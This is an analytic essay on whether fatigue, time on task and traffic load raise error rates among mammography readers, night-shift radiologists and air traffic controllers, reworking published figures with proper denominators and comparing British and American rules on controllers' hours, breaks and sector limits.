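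Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that whether stricter reading loses cancers depends on the starting threshold, which could explain why English readers lost none. Readers who recall women with only the faintest signs of cancer can become a little stricter and drop almost entirely harmless cases, while the same shift among readers who are already selective removes more real cancers. This is possible, but the Norwegian radiologists flagged a larger share of healthy women than the English readers did, so it isn't obvious that the English were less selective.

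A simpler explanation is that English readers did miss a few more cancers as they read more cases, but the study was too imprecise to show it. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, or 40 steps of five, that compounds to a fall of about 8 percent in the odds, with an interval from a fall of 21 percent to a rise of 3 percent.

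A threshold shift would cause a loss of about that size. Suppose a reader starts by catching 80 percent of cancers and wrongly flagging 4 percent of healthy women. If false alarms drop to 2.6 percent while d′ stays fixed, the catch rate falls to 74 percent, a relative loss of about 7 percent. The English data are compatible with both a loss of this size and no loss, so the results from the two countries may not conflict.

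Readers may raise their threshold for recall because cancers are so rare. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers respond to a long session much as people respond to rare targets: they demand more evidence and stop searching sooner. This would explain why reading speeds up as recalls fall. In Norway, the shorter reading time accounted for an estimated 17 percent of the decline in correctly flagged cancers.

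### What a compulsory break would do

If the threshold drifts upwards during a session, a break should lower it again, and the English figures suggest that breaks partly do this. Readers who had been away for at least eight hours began with a recall rate of about 5 percent. When the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes, the starting rate was 4.7 percent. Similarly, *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, found that readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after an hour's break than in the next ten.

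Frequent breaks would therefore mean more false alarms. If 200 cases were read in five sessions of 40 instead of one long session, the English recall rates imply that the average recall rate would rise from roughly 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent, or 5 to 6 extra recalls per 1,000 readings. If the 8 percent decline in detection is real, the short sessions would also find about one extra cancer per 4,000 readings. That is more than 20 extra recalls for each extra cancer, whereas in the trial as a whole about one recalled woman in five had cancer. Some people would accept that exchange, but a programme could make the same choice about how cautious to be by changing its recall policy, without scheduling breaks.

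Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise against limiting continuous reading. They recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases if they wish, with breaks when they choose and as few interruptions as possible. The readers in their study chose their own breaks, so the data are better evidence for allowing that choice than for removing breaks.

### The first few cases

Part of the improvement comes within the first few examinations of a batch. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading*, studied 121,652 screening examinations read by 15 American radiologists. The examinations used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. After adjustment for the women's characteristics and the time of reading, the false alarm rate was 11.5 percent for the first examination in a batch and 9.4 percent after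 three. The time spent on an examination without cancer fell from 3.2 to 2.7 minutes.

A stricter threshold would not fully explain these results, because on its own it should have lowered the catch rate from 82.6 percent to about 79 percent. The rate instead rose to 84.2 percent, though the rise could be due to chance. Abbey and colleagues attribute the improvement to perceptual adaptation, in which the visual system adjusts to the look of the images. AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost* reports that an accompanying editorial also considered a recalibrated threshold as an explanation. If radiologists do need a few cases to warm up, they have to warm up again after an interruption.

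### Why laboratory results look worse

Laboratory tests show larger changes. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reviewed six earlier experiments in which qualified readers read prepared sets of images. The table gives the change from the start to the end of a session, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that could easily be due to chance.

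| Images in the session | Share abnormal | Change in catch rate | Change in false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | 41% | +15 | −8 |
| 50 mammograms | 76% | −7* | −7* |
| 60 bone X-rays | 50% | −1* | −27 |
| 100 chest X-rays | 50% | −8 | −5* |
| 100 chest CT scans | 50% | −41 | −3* |

False alarms fell in every set, as they did in the screening programmes. The catch rate rose in the shortest session and fell in the longest ones. On the chest CTs, it fell too far for growing caution to explain. Among scans with lung nodules, readers gave the lowest possible score, meaning they saw no sign of a nodule, to 10 percent in the first 25 scans and 41 percent in the last 25.

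That experiment was also the only one in which readers did not control the pace, because the images scrolled at a fixed speed. A reader whose attention lapsed could not go back, like participants in Mackworth's Clock Test, whereas screening readers can look again. Control over pace may matter in other jobs too, since a study of airport baggage screeners found a clear decline over time only when the bags came quickly.

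The original researchers did not design these experiments to measure change over time. Most experiments used only a few case orders, so harder images could have ended up late in the session. The 2014 analysis also ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number.

Test sets also contain a far larger share of abnormal cases than screening does. Readers are less willing to call a case abnormal when abnormal cases are rare, so the decline should in theory be worse in real screening. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues predicted this in 2014, provided the laboratory changes reflected vigilance or rarity. The later English data showed a much smaller change, or none, in cancers caught. Self-pacing and freely chosen breaks probably explain some of the difference, and knowing that a real patient depends on the answer may also contribute.

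### Do errors peak after ten hours?

Radiologists' accuracy may fall by the end of a twelve-hour night even if it holds steady over two hours of reading. The largest study, by Tarek Hanna, Christine Lamoureux and colleagues (2018), used the records of a teleradiology company, whose radiologists interpret scans sent electronically from many hospitals. Health Imaging's *Long hours, high volumes escalate likelihood of radiologist error* reports that they found 4,294 major discrepancies in 2,922,377 examinations, or 0.15 percent. The number of discrepancies began to climb about nine hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

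Accounts of the study disagree about one of its central figures. Some say that errors occurred, on average, 8.97 hours into the shift. Health Imaging gives 8.97 hours as the average length of shifts that contained an error, compared with 7.98 hours for shifts without one. The second meaning is far more plausible. If errors came at random moments in a nine-hour shift, they would occur about four and a half hours in, on average. Most shifts lasted between five and eleven hours, so the average error could come almost nine hours in only if radiologists made nearly all of their mistakes at the very end of their shifts.

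On that reading, the difference in shift length is weak evidence of fatigue. Longer shifts give radiologists more chances to err, the same exposure problem that arose with busy shifts, so the same formula, μ + σ²/μ, applies. Error-free shifts averaged 7.98 hours with a standard deviation of 2.63. If radiologists made errors at a constant hourly rate, shifts with errors would average about 8.85 hours, close to the observed 8.97. All shifts averaged 67.6 examinations with a standard deviation of 60.2, so exposure alone would likewise produce an average of 121 examinations on shifts with errors, close to the observed 119.

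The late peak is harder to judge. Published accounts give the number of errors but not the number of examinations read in each hour, so the peak does not appear to be adjusted for reading volume. It may also reflect the same confusion between the time of an error and the length of a shift. If the company scheduled many shifts of 10 to 12 hours, most errors would occur in shifts of that length.

Earlier figures from the same company include the missing denominators. Michel and Shields (2010), in *Assessment of Interpretation Accuracy as a Function of Timing during Radiologists' Shift*, followed 19 radiologists who worked from 9 pm to 7 am. They found 167 discrepancies among 60,816 cases in the first two hours and 208 among 61,595 in the last two, or 2.7 and 3.4 per 1,000. The two, who both worked for the company, concluded that the time of the reading did not harm accuracy. But in their figures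 the discrepancy rate was 23 percent higher at the end of the night, a modest difference on the edge of statistical significance.

### The last two hours of the night

The clearest evidence that errors rise late in a shift comes from *Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents*, by Alexander Ruutiainen and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. This much smaller study covered residents on 12-hour night shifts. Senior radiologists checked all 8,062 of the residents' overnight reports and found 79 major discrepancies. The rates below are calculated from the paper's figures for the share of reports and discrepancies in each two-hour block.

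| Hours into the shift | Major discrepancies | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 12 | 1.0% |
| 4 to 6 | 13 | 0.7% |
| 6 to 8 | 12 | 0.8% |
| 8 to 10 | 12 | 0.7% |
| 10 to 12 | 23 | 1.9% |

The error rate per report stayed roughly level for ten hours and then more than doubled. Because this is a rate per report, a larger number of reports cannot explain the rise. Some of the increase came from a different mix of scans, since residents made more errors on CT and ultrasound than on X-rays. After adjustment for this and for whether the patient was already in hospital, the odds of an error were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours as earlier in the night (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). This estimate is based on only 23 late errors, but comparing early and late error rates is the right way to test whether accuracy falls with time spent reading.

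Radiology fellows, more experienced doctors who have finished their general training and are specialising further, show a similar pattern. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020) covers 10,090 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 fellows read outside normal working hours. At night, their error rate rose from 2.5 percent in the first half of an assignment to 3.7 percent in the second.

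The effects of hours worked and time of day are hard to separate, because the last two hours of a night shift fall in the early morning, when people are naturally sleepiest. The fellows' error rate was 2.0 percent during the day and 3.0 percent at night, so the time of day may itself matter. That comparison doesn't show how much of the rise during the night came from the hours already worked.

The rise may have causes other than fatigue. Patient Safety Solutions points out that a radiologist may rush to finish the remaining reports before leaving, or lose time to the handover. A shorter shift would not solve that problem, because radiologists could still face the same pressures at the end of it.

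Laboratory tests can rule out this kind of rush. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues, who tested people before and after a day of ordinary clinical work. In one, 40 readers looked for bone fractures. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. It fell from 0.885 in the morning to 0.852 after work. This measure doesn't depend on how suspicious an image must look before a reader calls it abnormal, so the drop means that readers became worse at telling abnormal images from normal ones.

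The effect varied between tests. In a test with chest CTs, accuracy fell from 79 to 75 percent among residents but did not change among senior radiologists. In a third test, 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours scored 0.945 at detecting major fractures, compared with 0.944 for 20 who were fresh. An ordinary working day seems to have little effect on the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

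Accuracy fell further after a night shift. Twelve radiologists scored 0.926 on bone X-rays during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift. The daytime test took place at 4 pm, near the end of a nine-hour working day, so the radiologists had already worked many hours before both tests. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to lost sleep and the time of day.

### Ending the night earlier

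One hospital department responded to the residents' late errors by shortening weekday night shifts from 12 hours to 10 in July 2010. The rate of major discrepancies fell from 1.0 percent on the 12-hour shifts of early 2010 to 0.5 percent on the 10-hour shifts (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011, *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate*).

The rate fell by more than the change in hours can easily explain. Removing the last two hours from the old schedule would have left a rate of about 0.8 or 0.9 percent, so the remaining hours must have improved as well. Residents may have paced themselves better with less of the night ahead of them, or something else may have changed that summer, which the comparison could not rule out because it had no control group.

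Limits on consecutive nights are harder to defend. Hanna and colleagues found no significant link between errors and consecutive days worked. The Pennsylvania department had to break up its two-week runs of night duty, so it brought in another resident for a single Saturday. Ruutiainen, Scanlon and Itri (2011), in *The Negative Impact of Limiting Consecutive Nights of Night Float*, found a major discrepancy rate of 1.8 percent on those isolated Saturdays, against 0.8 percent on Saturdays that began a run. They suggest that residents prepared less well for a one-off night, so a rule meant to prevent fatigue may put a less prepared person on duty. The comparison covers only 52 shifts.

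The evidence supports limiting the length of night shifts more than it supports limiting the time between breaks. Readers who set their own pace miss few extra cancers, if any, over two hours, and compulsory breaks would bring extra false alarms. Long nights do seem to make radiologists less accurate, particularly after the tenth hour, although nobody has separated the effect of the hours worked from the effect of the early morning. If fresh readers had taken over the residents' last two hours and made errors at the earlier rate, they would have avoided only 11 to 14 of the 79 major discrepancies. The department would have had to find people to read about 15 percent of the night's scans, and if the early morning was the cause, those people would have made some of the same mistakes.

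## Do controllers make more errors in heavy traffic or after longer on position?

Air traffic control has an advantage over radiology for studying errors, because a computer detects them in much of the airspace. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used the term operational error for a loss of required separation attributable to air traffic control. At its en route centres, which guide aircraft between airports, two aircraft generally had to be at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. According to Schroeder, Bailey and colleagues (2006), in *A Human Factors Review of the Operational Error Literature*, software introduced at these centres in the mid-1980s alerted a manager whenever two aircraft came closer than the standard allowed. Errors were therefore about as likely to be detected in heavy traffic as in light traffic, whereas a hospital may find different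 shares of the errors made on busy and quiet shifts. Control towers and approach facilities still depended on people to report errors.

Most of these errors were not near-collisions. *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, 2012) sorted 1,293 of them by how much of the required separation remained when the aircraft were closest. The aircraft kept at least 90 percent of the required separation in one dimension in 26 percent of cases, and they kept less than 34 percent in only 15 cases.

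About 35 percent of the errors the FAA recorded from 1997 to 2000 happened in the controller's first 20 minutes on position, and most errors in the late 1980s happened in traffic of average or below-average complexity. Oddly, these figures seem to suggest that controllers are less likely to make errors in heavy traffic and after longer on position. For decades the FAA could not explain these patterns because it knew what controllers were doing when they made errors, but not how much time they spent doing the same things without making one.

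### Many remedies, few evaluations

Schroeder and colleagues at the FAA's medical research institute reviewed 154 documents from 1960 to 2005, looking for error-reduction methods the agency could use immediately. National traffic volume was the best predictor of the number of errors. But the number of aircraft a controller was handling when an error occurred had stayed much the same over the previous seven years, even as national traffic changed.

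These two findings are compatible. If extra flights fill quiet hours, or lead managers to open more sectors (the blocks of airspace that controllers divide between them), controllers work more hours at the same load. The number of errors then rises because there are more hours in which to make them.

Schroeder and colleagues also collected 222 initiatives to reduce errors, dating from 1986 to 2005. Some were probably duplicates, and others may never have been carried out. Reports described several as successful, but the team found little documentation to support this. One change that was evaluated, a redesign of congested sectors at the Indianapolis and Cleveland centres, reduced the demand on neighbouring sectors, but the error rate was the same in the two years after the redesign as in the two years before.

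Even a careful comparison of this kind can mislead, because the number of recorded errors depends on reporting rules. Reported errors rose 53 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010. NATCA (2011), the controllers' union, attributed much of the increase to policies that encouraged people to report errors without fear of punishment, and some of it to a high proportion of trainees. If a workload cap had been introduced in 2009, reported errors might have risen even if the cap reduced actual errors.

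### Errors per controller still on position

Managers often blamed the early errors on poor handovers between controllers. Another possible explanation was that every period on position includes a first ten minutes but few last two hours, so more errors should happen early even if the risk never changes. Researchers could not test this for years because labour agreements prevented the FAA from releasing records of how long controllers worked when nothing went wrong.

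Bailey eventually obtained those records for 2006 from the six en route centres with the most errors: Chicago, Washington, Indianapolis, New York, Cleveland and Atlanta. They contained 1,397,206 periods on position and 290 errors by radar controllers, who have the main responsibility for keeping aircraft apart.

It is easy to choose the wrong denominator here. The most common length for a period was 40 to 50 minutes, so dividing the errors in each interval by the number of periods that ended in it would make the first ten minutes look dangerous. But a controller who leaves after 45 minutes could also have made an error in each of the earlier intervals. The correct denominator is everyone still on position. If E<sub>m</sub> is the number of errors in interval m, and N<sub>i</sub> is the number of periods that ended in interval i, the error rate is

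E<sub>m</sub> / (N<sub>m</sub> + N<sub>m+1</sub> + … + N<sub>13</sub>).

The last column below gives this rate, calculated from Bailey's counts.

| Minutes on position | Errors | Controllers still on position | Errors per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 30–40 | 36 | 1,035,214 | 3.5 |
| 40–50 | 25 | 874,583 | 2.9 |
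| 50–60 | 24 | 681,312 | 3.5 |
| 60–70 | 26 | 510,628 | 5.1 |
| 70–80 | 15 | 372,515 | 4.0 |
| 80–90 | 6 | 257,452 | 2.3 |
| 90–100 | 4 | 160,713 | 2.5 |
| 100–110 | 3 | 100,192 | 3.0 |
| 110–120 | 4 | 66,204 | 6.0 |
| Over 120 | 2 | 46,872 | 4.3 |

Errors fell from 52 in the first interval to 4 in the twelfth, but by then 95 percent of the periods on position had ended. The first 20 minutes contained 33 percent of the errors and 34 percent of the intervals worked. The greater amount of time worked early on therefore explains almost all of the early peak in errors.

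Error rates for single ten-minute intervals fluctuate because the counts are small, but the rate pooled by hour is nearly flat. In the first hour, controllers made 230 errors in 6,410,530 intervals, or 3.6 per 100,000. In the second hour, they made 58 in 1,467,704, or 4.0 per 100,000.

The error rate also did not rise after the first half-hour on position, the point at which detection dropped in Mackworth's Clock Test. It was 3.8 per 100,000 in the first half-hour and 3.3 in the second. Directing aircraft may not wear down attention the way watching a clock hand does.

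Controllers made 290 errors in 1,397,206 periods on position, or about 21 per 100,000 periods (one in every 4,800). Bailey's report gives the average risk as four errors for every 100,000 times a controller signs on, but that figure is the rate for each ten-minute interval.

### Could fatigue still matter?

The calculation slightly understates the rate in the second hour because it counts a controller who left three minutes into a ten-minute interval as present for all of it, and a larger share of controllers left during the later intervals. If controllers who left partway through are counted as present for half the interval, the rates become 3.9 per 100,000 in the first hour and 4.7 in the second. The second-hour rate is then 22 percent higher, but with only 58 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 percent lower to 62 percent higher than in the first hour.

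Nobody assigned controllers to short or long periods at random, either. If supervisors relieve people sooner in heavy traffic and leave them longer when it is light, the later intervals will contain easier work, which could hide the effects of fatigue. A staff shortage could have the opposite effect by keeping controllers on position during the busiest hours. Bailey's data do not include traffic levels, so they cannot show which happened.

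Bailey suggests that the higher rates after about an hour may be a sign of mental fatigue, and estimates that 21 of the 65 errors around that time were more than a base rate of three per 100,000 would produce. But the average rate across all the intervals was 3.7, so a base rate of three makes ordinary intervals look unusual. The same method would find about 15 excess errors between 20 and 30 minutes, when few people would expect a controller to be tired. At the average rate, the interval from 60 to 70 minutes would have had about 19 errors instead of 26. With 13 intervals to choose from, a peak that size could easily be due to chance. Bailey also cautions that there are not enough data to draw conclusions about fatigue.

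Even if fatigue caused the whole difference in error rates between the first and second hours, a one-hour limit would have prevented only 5 to 10 of the year's 290 errors, depending on how the partial intervals are counted. It would also have required at least one extra handover in each of the more than 510,000 periods that lasted over an hour. The data provide little evidence about a third consecutive hour, because only 3 percent of periods lasted more than two hours and they produced just two errors.

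Claims about fatigue over a whole working day face the same exposure problem, as did the studies of when radiologists make errors during their shifts. Controllers make the fewest errors in the seventh and eighth hours of an eight-hour day, according to figures in the 2006 review, but these are raw counts. In a 1999 study of shift work, summarised in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports*, many of the fatigue measures could not be analysed properly because they were confounded with the amount of traffic. Researchers would need an estimate of exposure to compare error rates at different times of day, according to the study.

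### Do handovers cause errors?

Poor handovers could still cause some errors even if the overall error rate is flat. To check this, Bailey compared the error rates in the first and second ten minutes. The unrounded rates differ by 0.3 per 100,000, which corresponds to four or five of the 52 errors in the first interval. The published rates are 4 and 3 per 100,000, a difference that would mean handovers caused 14 of those errors, but most of it comes from rounding.

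Official investigators also rarely blamed the handover briefing. In 1979 and 1980, they named it as a direct cause of less than 1 percent of en route errors, although a later FAA report put the share at 12 percent across all types of facility. Even so, the FAA repeatedly focused on briefings when it tried to reduce errors.

An incoming controller can misunderstand the traffic even when the briefing covers every item on the checklist, so an investigator who checks only whether the briefing was complete may miss the real problem. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, describe how the incoming controller should build a mental picture of the traffic. The controller studies the display, listens to the briefing, works out what the previous controller was planning and imagines how that plan will unfold. Someone who knows the sector well may skip the last two steps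 and rely on a general feel for it. They might then not realise, for example, that a particular aircraft needs to turn within ten minutes.

A controller may take over a position to let a colleague rest or to relieve one who has too much work, and may have plenty of time or very little to do it. Bailey and colleagues found that these situations involve different human factors, which one checklist cannot cover. This is a reason to give people enough time for a handover, particularly if a time-on-task cap makes handovers more frequent.

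### Errors in light traffic

The case against heavy traffic also needs a denominator. David Schroeder and Lendell Nye examined errors at en route centres from 1985 to 1988 in a volume edited by Rodgers (1993), *An Examination of the Operational Error Database for Air Route Traffic Control*. Their 2,048 cases included some in which an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without permission but stayed far enough from other aircraft. Investigators had rated the complexity of the traffic on a five-point scale:

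| Complexity | Share of errors | Average number of aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.4% | 4.0 |
| Below average | 17.3% | 6.0 |
| Average | 38.9% | 8.7 |
| Above average | 28.5% | 11.4 |
| Complex | 7.9% | 14.3 |

About 64 percent of the errors happened in traffic of average complexity or below. Schroeder and Nye had no data on how much time controllers spent at each level, so this figure doesn't show whether errors are more likely in complex traffic. If controllers spent 80 percent of their time in average or easier traffic, their hourly error rate would be 2.25 times as high in more complex traffic. If they split their time equally between the two, the rate would be 44 percent lower in more complex traffic.

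Stager and Hameluck's (1990) study of Canadian controllers' errors has the same limitation. The National Research Council cites it and related Canadian work as evidence that errors are associated with low to moderate workload, not only high workload. Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, point out that such figures may arise simply because heavy workload is less common.

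Comparing errors with one another avoids part of this problem. In the same 1993 volume, Mark Rodgers and Nye used about 1,050 cases from 1988 to 1991 to examine whether errors were more serious in heavier traffic. Controllers were handling an average of 8.4 aircraft during minor errors and 8.5 during moderate ones, and neither the number of aircraft nor the complexity rating was significantly associated with severity. Heavy traffic does not seem to make errors more serious, but a comparison among errors cannot show whether it makes them more frequent.

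Even an hourly error rate would not show whether controllers miss a larger share of conflicts when they are busy, because nobody records all the conflicts they notice and prevent. Heavy traffic also creates more conflicts. Six aircraft form 15 possible pairs and twelve form 66, although most pairs are never on course to meet. A controller who always caught the same share of conflicts would therefore make more errors in a crowded sector.

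This difference affects which kind of cap might help. An intake cap that spreads flights out in time can prevent some conflicts, so it could reduce errors even if controllers get no better at spotting them. A throughput cap that divides the same aircraft among more controllers does not prevent conflicts, so it has to reduce errors by helping controllers catch a larger share of them. Making an AI agent wait does not prevent harmful actions from reaching reviewers if those actions stay in the queue.

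### What controllers stop noticing

Endsley and Rodgers tested controllers' awareness more directly. They replayed 14 operational errors from the Atlanta centre for 20 experienced controllers there, using recorded radar data and radio conversations. Each controller watched the ten minutes before about three of the errors, in sectors they were qualified to work. The replay stopped twice, two minutes before the error and at the moment it happened. The screen went blank, and the controllers marked every aircraft on a map, then answered questions about each one.

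On average, about 13 aircraft were present, and the controllers reported two-thirds of them. Their recall dropped quickly once there were more than eight to ten aircraft. They also knew less about the aircraft they did remember, including their altitude, speed and heading. The number of aircraft explained about a third of the variation in the share that controllers reported.

Controllers' ability to identify aircraft that were too close, or soon would be, showed no such drop. Endsley and Rodgers suggest that busy controllers let go of less important details to concentrate on keeping aircraft apart. The error records partly fit this explanation. Schroeder and Nye found that mistakes in updating flight information contributed to 37 percent of errors in traffic that was unusually heavy for the centre, but to only 16 percent of those in light traffic.

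Giving up those details is risky because a controller who does not check whether an aircraft has followed an instruction may not notice that the pilot misheard it. Controllers in the experiment recognised only 23 percent of the aircraft that had not yet finished carrying out an instruction, and they did worse at this as traffic increased.

Controllers identified 86 percent of the conflicting pairs overall, but they rarely anticipated the actual errors. In 10 of the 14 replays, none of the four controllers watching named the two aircraft involved when the replay stopped two minutes before the error. The 86 percent probably reflects mostly conflicts that had already developed, when it was too late to prevent a loss of separation. The experiment therefore does not show that controllers can still spot conflicts in time when traffic is heavy.

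The controllers were only watching replays, which may have reduced their awareness. In an earlier simulation with a similar awareness test, trainees who directed the traffic themselves remembered the aircraft better than these experienced controllers did. The replays were also busier than normal for Atlanta, where the average was about 8 aircraft. The experiment is good evidence that people lose track of details as the number of aircraft grows, but eight to ten aircraft is not an established safe limit for working controllers.

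### Too little to do

Low workload may also cause errors, a problem known as underload. A controller with little traffic can become bored and less alert, and may respond slowly when something unexpected happens. Paying attention when little is going on also takes continuous effort, which can be tiring. The National Research Council therefore distinguishes task load, such as the number of aircraft, from mental workload, the effort the person has to make.

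Evidence that underload causes operational errors is weak because it relies largely on the same counts of errors in light traffic, and distraction or misjudgement can also cause errors when there are few aircraft. In one of the Atlanta errors, the sector contained only two aircraft. The controller knew they were getting too close but had misjudged how quickly they would climb and converge, and a larger workload would not obviously have helped.

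In heavy traffic, controllers can compensate for overload by putting off less important tasks, leaving more space between aircraft or asking a colleague to take something over. The National Research Council notes that their performance can therefore hold steady as traffic grows, while they have less capacity left for an emergency. Routine records may show no increase in errors until these methods stop working. Managers try to keep traffic below that point, so the records contain few examples of what happens beyond it.

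The Council cautiously concludes that both very low and very high loads can harm performance. This is a reasonable warning, but the error counts do not show how low or how high the load must be before performance suffers.

### Counting aircraft is not enough

The number of aircraft is a poor measure of a controller's workload. Two streams of aircraft cruising at different heights may need little attention, while a few aircraft climbing and descending through each other's paths can need constant adjustment. Bad weather, a mix of fast and slow aircraft, crowded radio channels and airspace reserved for the military also add to the work.

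In Schroeder and Nye's data, 53 percent of errors at the Los Angeles centre happened when the controller had six or fewer aircraft, the highest share of any centre. Yet investigators rated the traffic as more complex than average in 46 percent of the centre's errors, compared with 36 percent nationally. A cap of, say, ten aircraft per controller would not have affected most of the Los Angeles errors.

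Ratings of complexity have problems too. Investigators made them after the error, so knowing that it had happened may have influenced their judgement. They had little guidance and rated inconsistently, describing traffic as easy with as many as 13 aircraft and as complex with as few as 5.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a 1989 study that compared sectors at the Chicago centre using a separate index of complexity, which reflected features such as difficult control adjustments, climbing and descending traffic, and the mix of aircraft. The index had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of errors in a sector, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation. But the number of errors also depends on how much traffic a sector handles, and the correlation does not adjust for this.

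In one comparison that accounts for traffic volume, smaller sectors handled 52 percent of the traffic between 1999 and 2003 but had 64 percent of the errors. Their error rate per unit of traffic was about 1.6 times the rate in larger sectors. Small sectors may be in more difficult airspace, but size itself could contribute. Aircraft cross a small sector quickly, which gives the controller less time to build a picture of the traffic and requires more handovers to neighboring controllers. Splitting a busy sector in two reduces the number of aircraft each controller handles, but coordination between the two controllers takes up some of the effort saved.

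## How does air traffic control limit workload, and what does that cost?

Air traffic control uses all three kinds of workload cap. Rules limit how long a controller can work, supervisors divide busy airspace among more controllers, and traffic managers hold aircraft on the ground when the airspace ahead is full.

### Hours, breaks and rest

Britain introduced compulsory limits on controllers' hours in 1992, after concerns that some worked too much and that some shift patterns caused fatigue. A more flexible system has since replaced those limits, according to *CAA Policy on Air Traffic Controllers' Rostering System(s)* (2021), from Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). European Union rules, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, require each provider of air traffic services to set its own limits, using scientific principles, its own data and best practice. The CAA recommends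 limits that build on the 1992 scheme. Providers can propose different ones, but if they adopt the recommended limits, the CAA doesn't expect further scientific evidence that those limits are adequate.

In the United States, the limits come partly from the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities* and partly from the agency's contract with the controllers' union, NATCA. Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, she explains that under the contract, controllers should not have to work more than two hours in a row without a break. The British figures below come from the UK CAA's *CAA Decision to amend AMC and GM for UK Reg (EU) 2017/373* (2021).

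| | Britain (recommended) | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time without a break | 2 hours, or 4 when work is light and sporadic | 2 hours |
| Length of break | 30 minutes after 2 hours | "Of a reasonable duration" |
| Longest duty | 10 hours, or 8 for a start before 6:30 am | 10 hours of operational work |
| Rest between duties | 12 hours | 10 hours, or 12 after a midnight shift |
| Consecutive work | 6 days or 50 hours, then 60 hours off | 6 shifts, with 30 consecutive hours off every 7 days |

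British controllers who start before 6 am should also work no more than 90 minutes at a time. This shorter limit makes sense if the time of day matters as much as the hours worked, as studies of radiologists' night shifts suggest it might. The evidence for a two-hour limit in particular is thin. In American records from 2006, controllers' error rates were nearly flat over the first two hours, and too few work periods lasted longer to show how error rates change after that.

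The FAA has already relaxed one limit to meet staffing needs. In January 2025, after a report by a panel of fatigue experts, it began requiring 12 hours off before a midnight shift. FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* (2025) suspended that requirement for all of 2026. The agency and the union agreed on 10 hours instead, according to FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers*. Officials said that the change would make it easier to staff facilities and that controllers would still be well rested.

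The FAA and the union had also agreed in July 2024 to develop minimum break lengths. FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), a notice that took effect in August 2026, mentions this agreement but sets no minimum. It does change the ban on sleeping, which used to apply whenever a controller had assigned duties and now applies only in areas where people are controlling aircraft.

Facilities do not always follow the rules on rest. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) reports that the FAA found more than 4,000 violations of its fatigue rules in published schedules for 2024. The scheduling software that most facilities use checks schedules against only a few of those rules.

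### What breaks cost in staff

When a controller takes a break, somebody else usually has to take over. The CAA's guidance includes a formula for the minimum number of controllers that a unit needs:

C = N × D / (365 − R)

Here N is the number of controllers who must attend each day, D is the number of days a year the unit is open, and R is the number of days a year each controller is unavailable because of leave, rest days and so on.

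One of the CAA's examples is a unit with two positions, open 16 hours a day all year. Two shifts of two people would fill both positions if nobody took a break. The CAA adds a relief controller to each shift, so the unit needs 6 controllers on duty each day instead of 4. If each controller is unavailable for 120 days a year, the unit must employ 8.9 controllers, which rounds up to 9. Without the relief controllers it would need 6, so breaks increase the staff by half.

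Under the British rule, a controller who rests for 30 minutes after every two hours is on position 80 percent of the time, so one relief controller can cover breaks for four positions. The rule therefore requires at least about 25 percent more staff. Small units need a larger percentage increase because even a unit with fewer than four positions needs a whole relief controller on each shift.

### Limits on traffic in a sector

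Limits on hours do not stop too many aircraft from arriving at once, so the FAA also gives each sector and airport a number called the Monitor Alert Parameter. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes how a computer system forecasts traffic and raises an alert for any 15-minute interval in which demand would exceed the parameter.

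FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* describes how traffic managers handle alerts. They preferably look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, so they have time to respond before the aircraft arrive. They work out the likely effect of the extra traffic and recommend what to do. For the more serious red alerts, they must notify the staff responsible for that airspace and record what action they took, "if any". If the same sector keeps triggering alerts at the same time of day, they look for a lasting solution, such as redesigning the sector.

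The parameter is therefore closer to an alarm than a cap. The procedure does not automatically keep the next aircraft out, and managers can raise or lower the number as conditions change, for example if a storm reduces what a controller can handle. The FAA describes the alert as a warning that efficiency may suffer and does not present the number as the point at which traffic becomes unsafe.

The FAA has tried to make the number of aircraft that triggers a sector alert reflect workload. The old formula used the average time aircraft spent in a sector. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* replaced it with a model of the work aircraft create. This should help, since the number of aircraft alone is a poor guide to workload.

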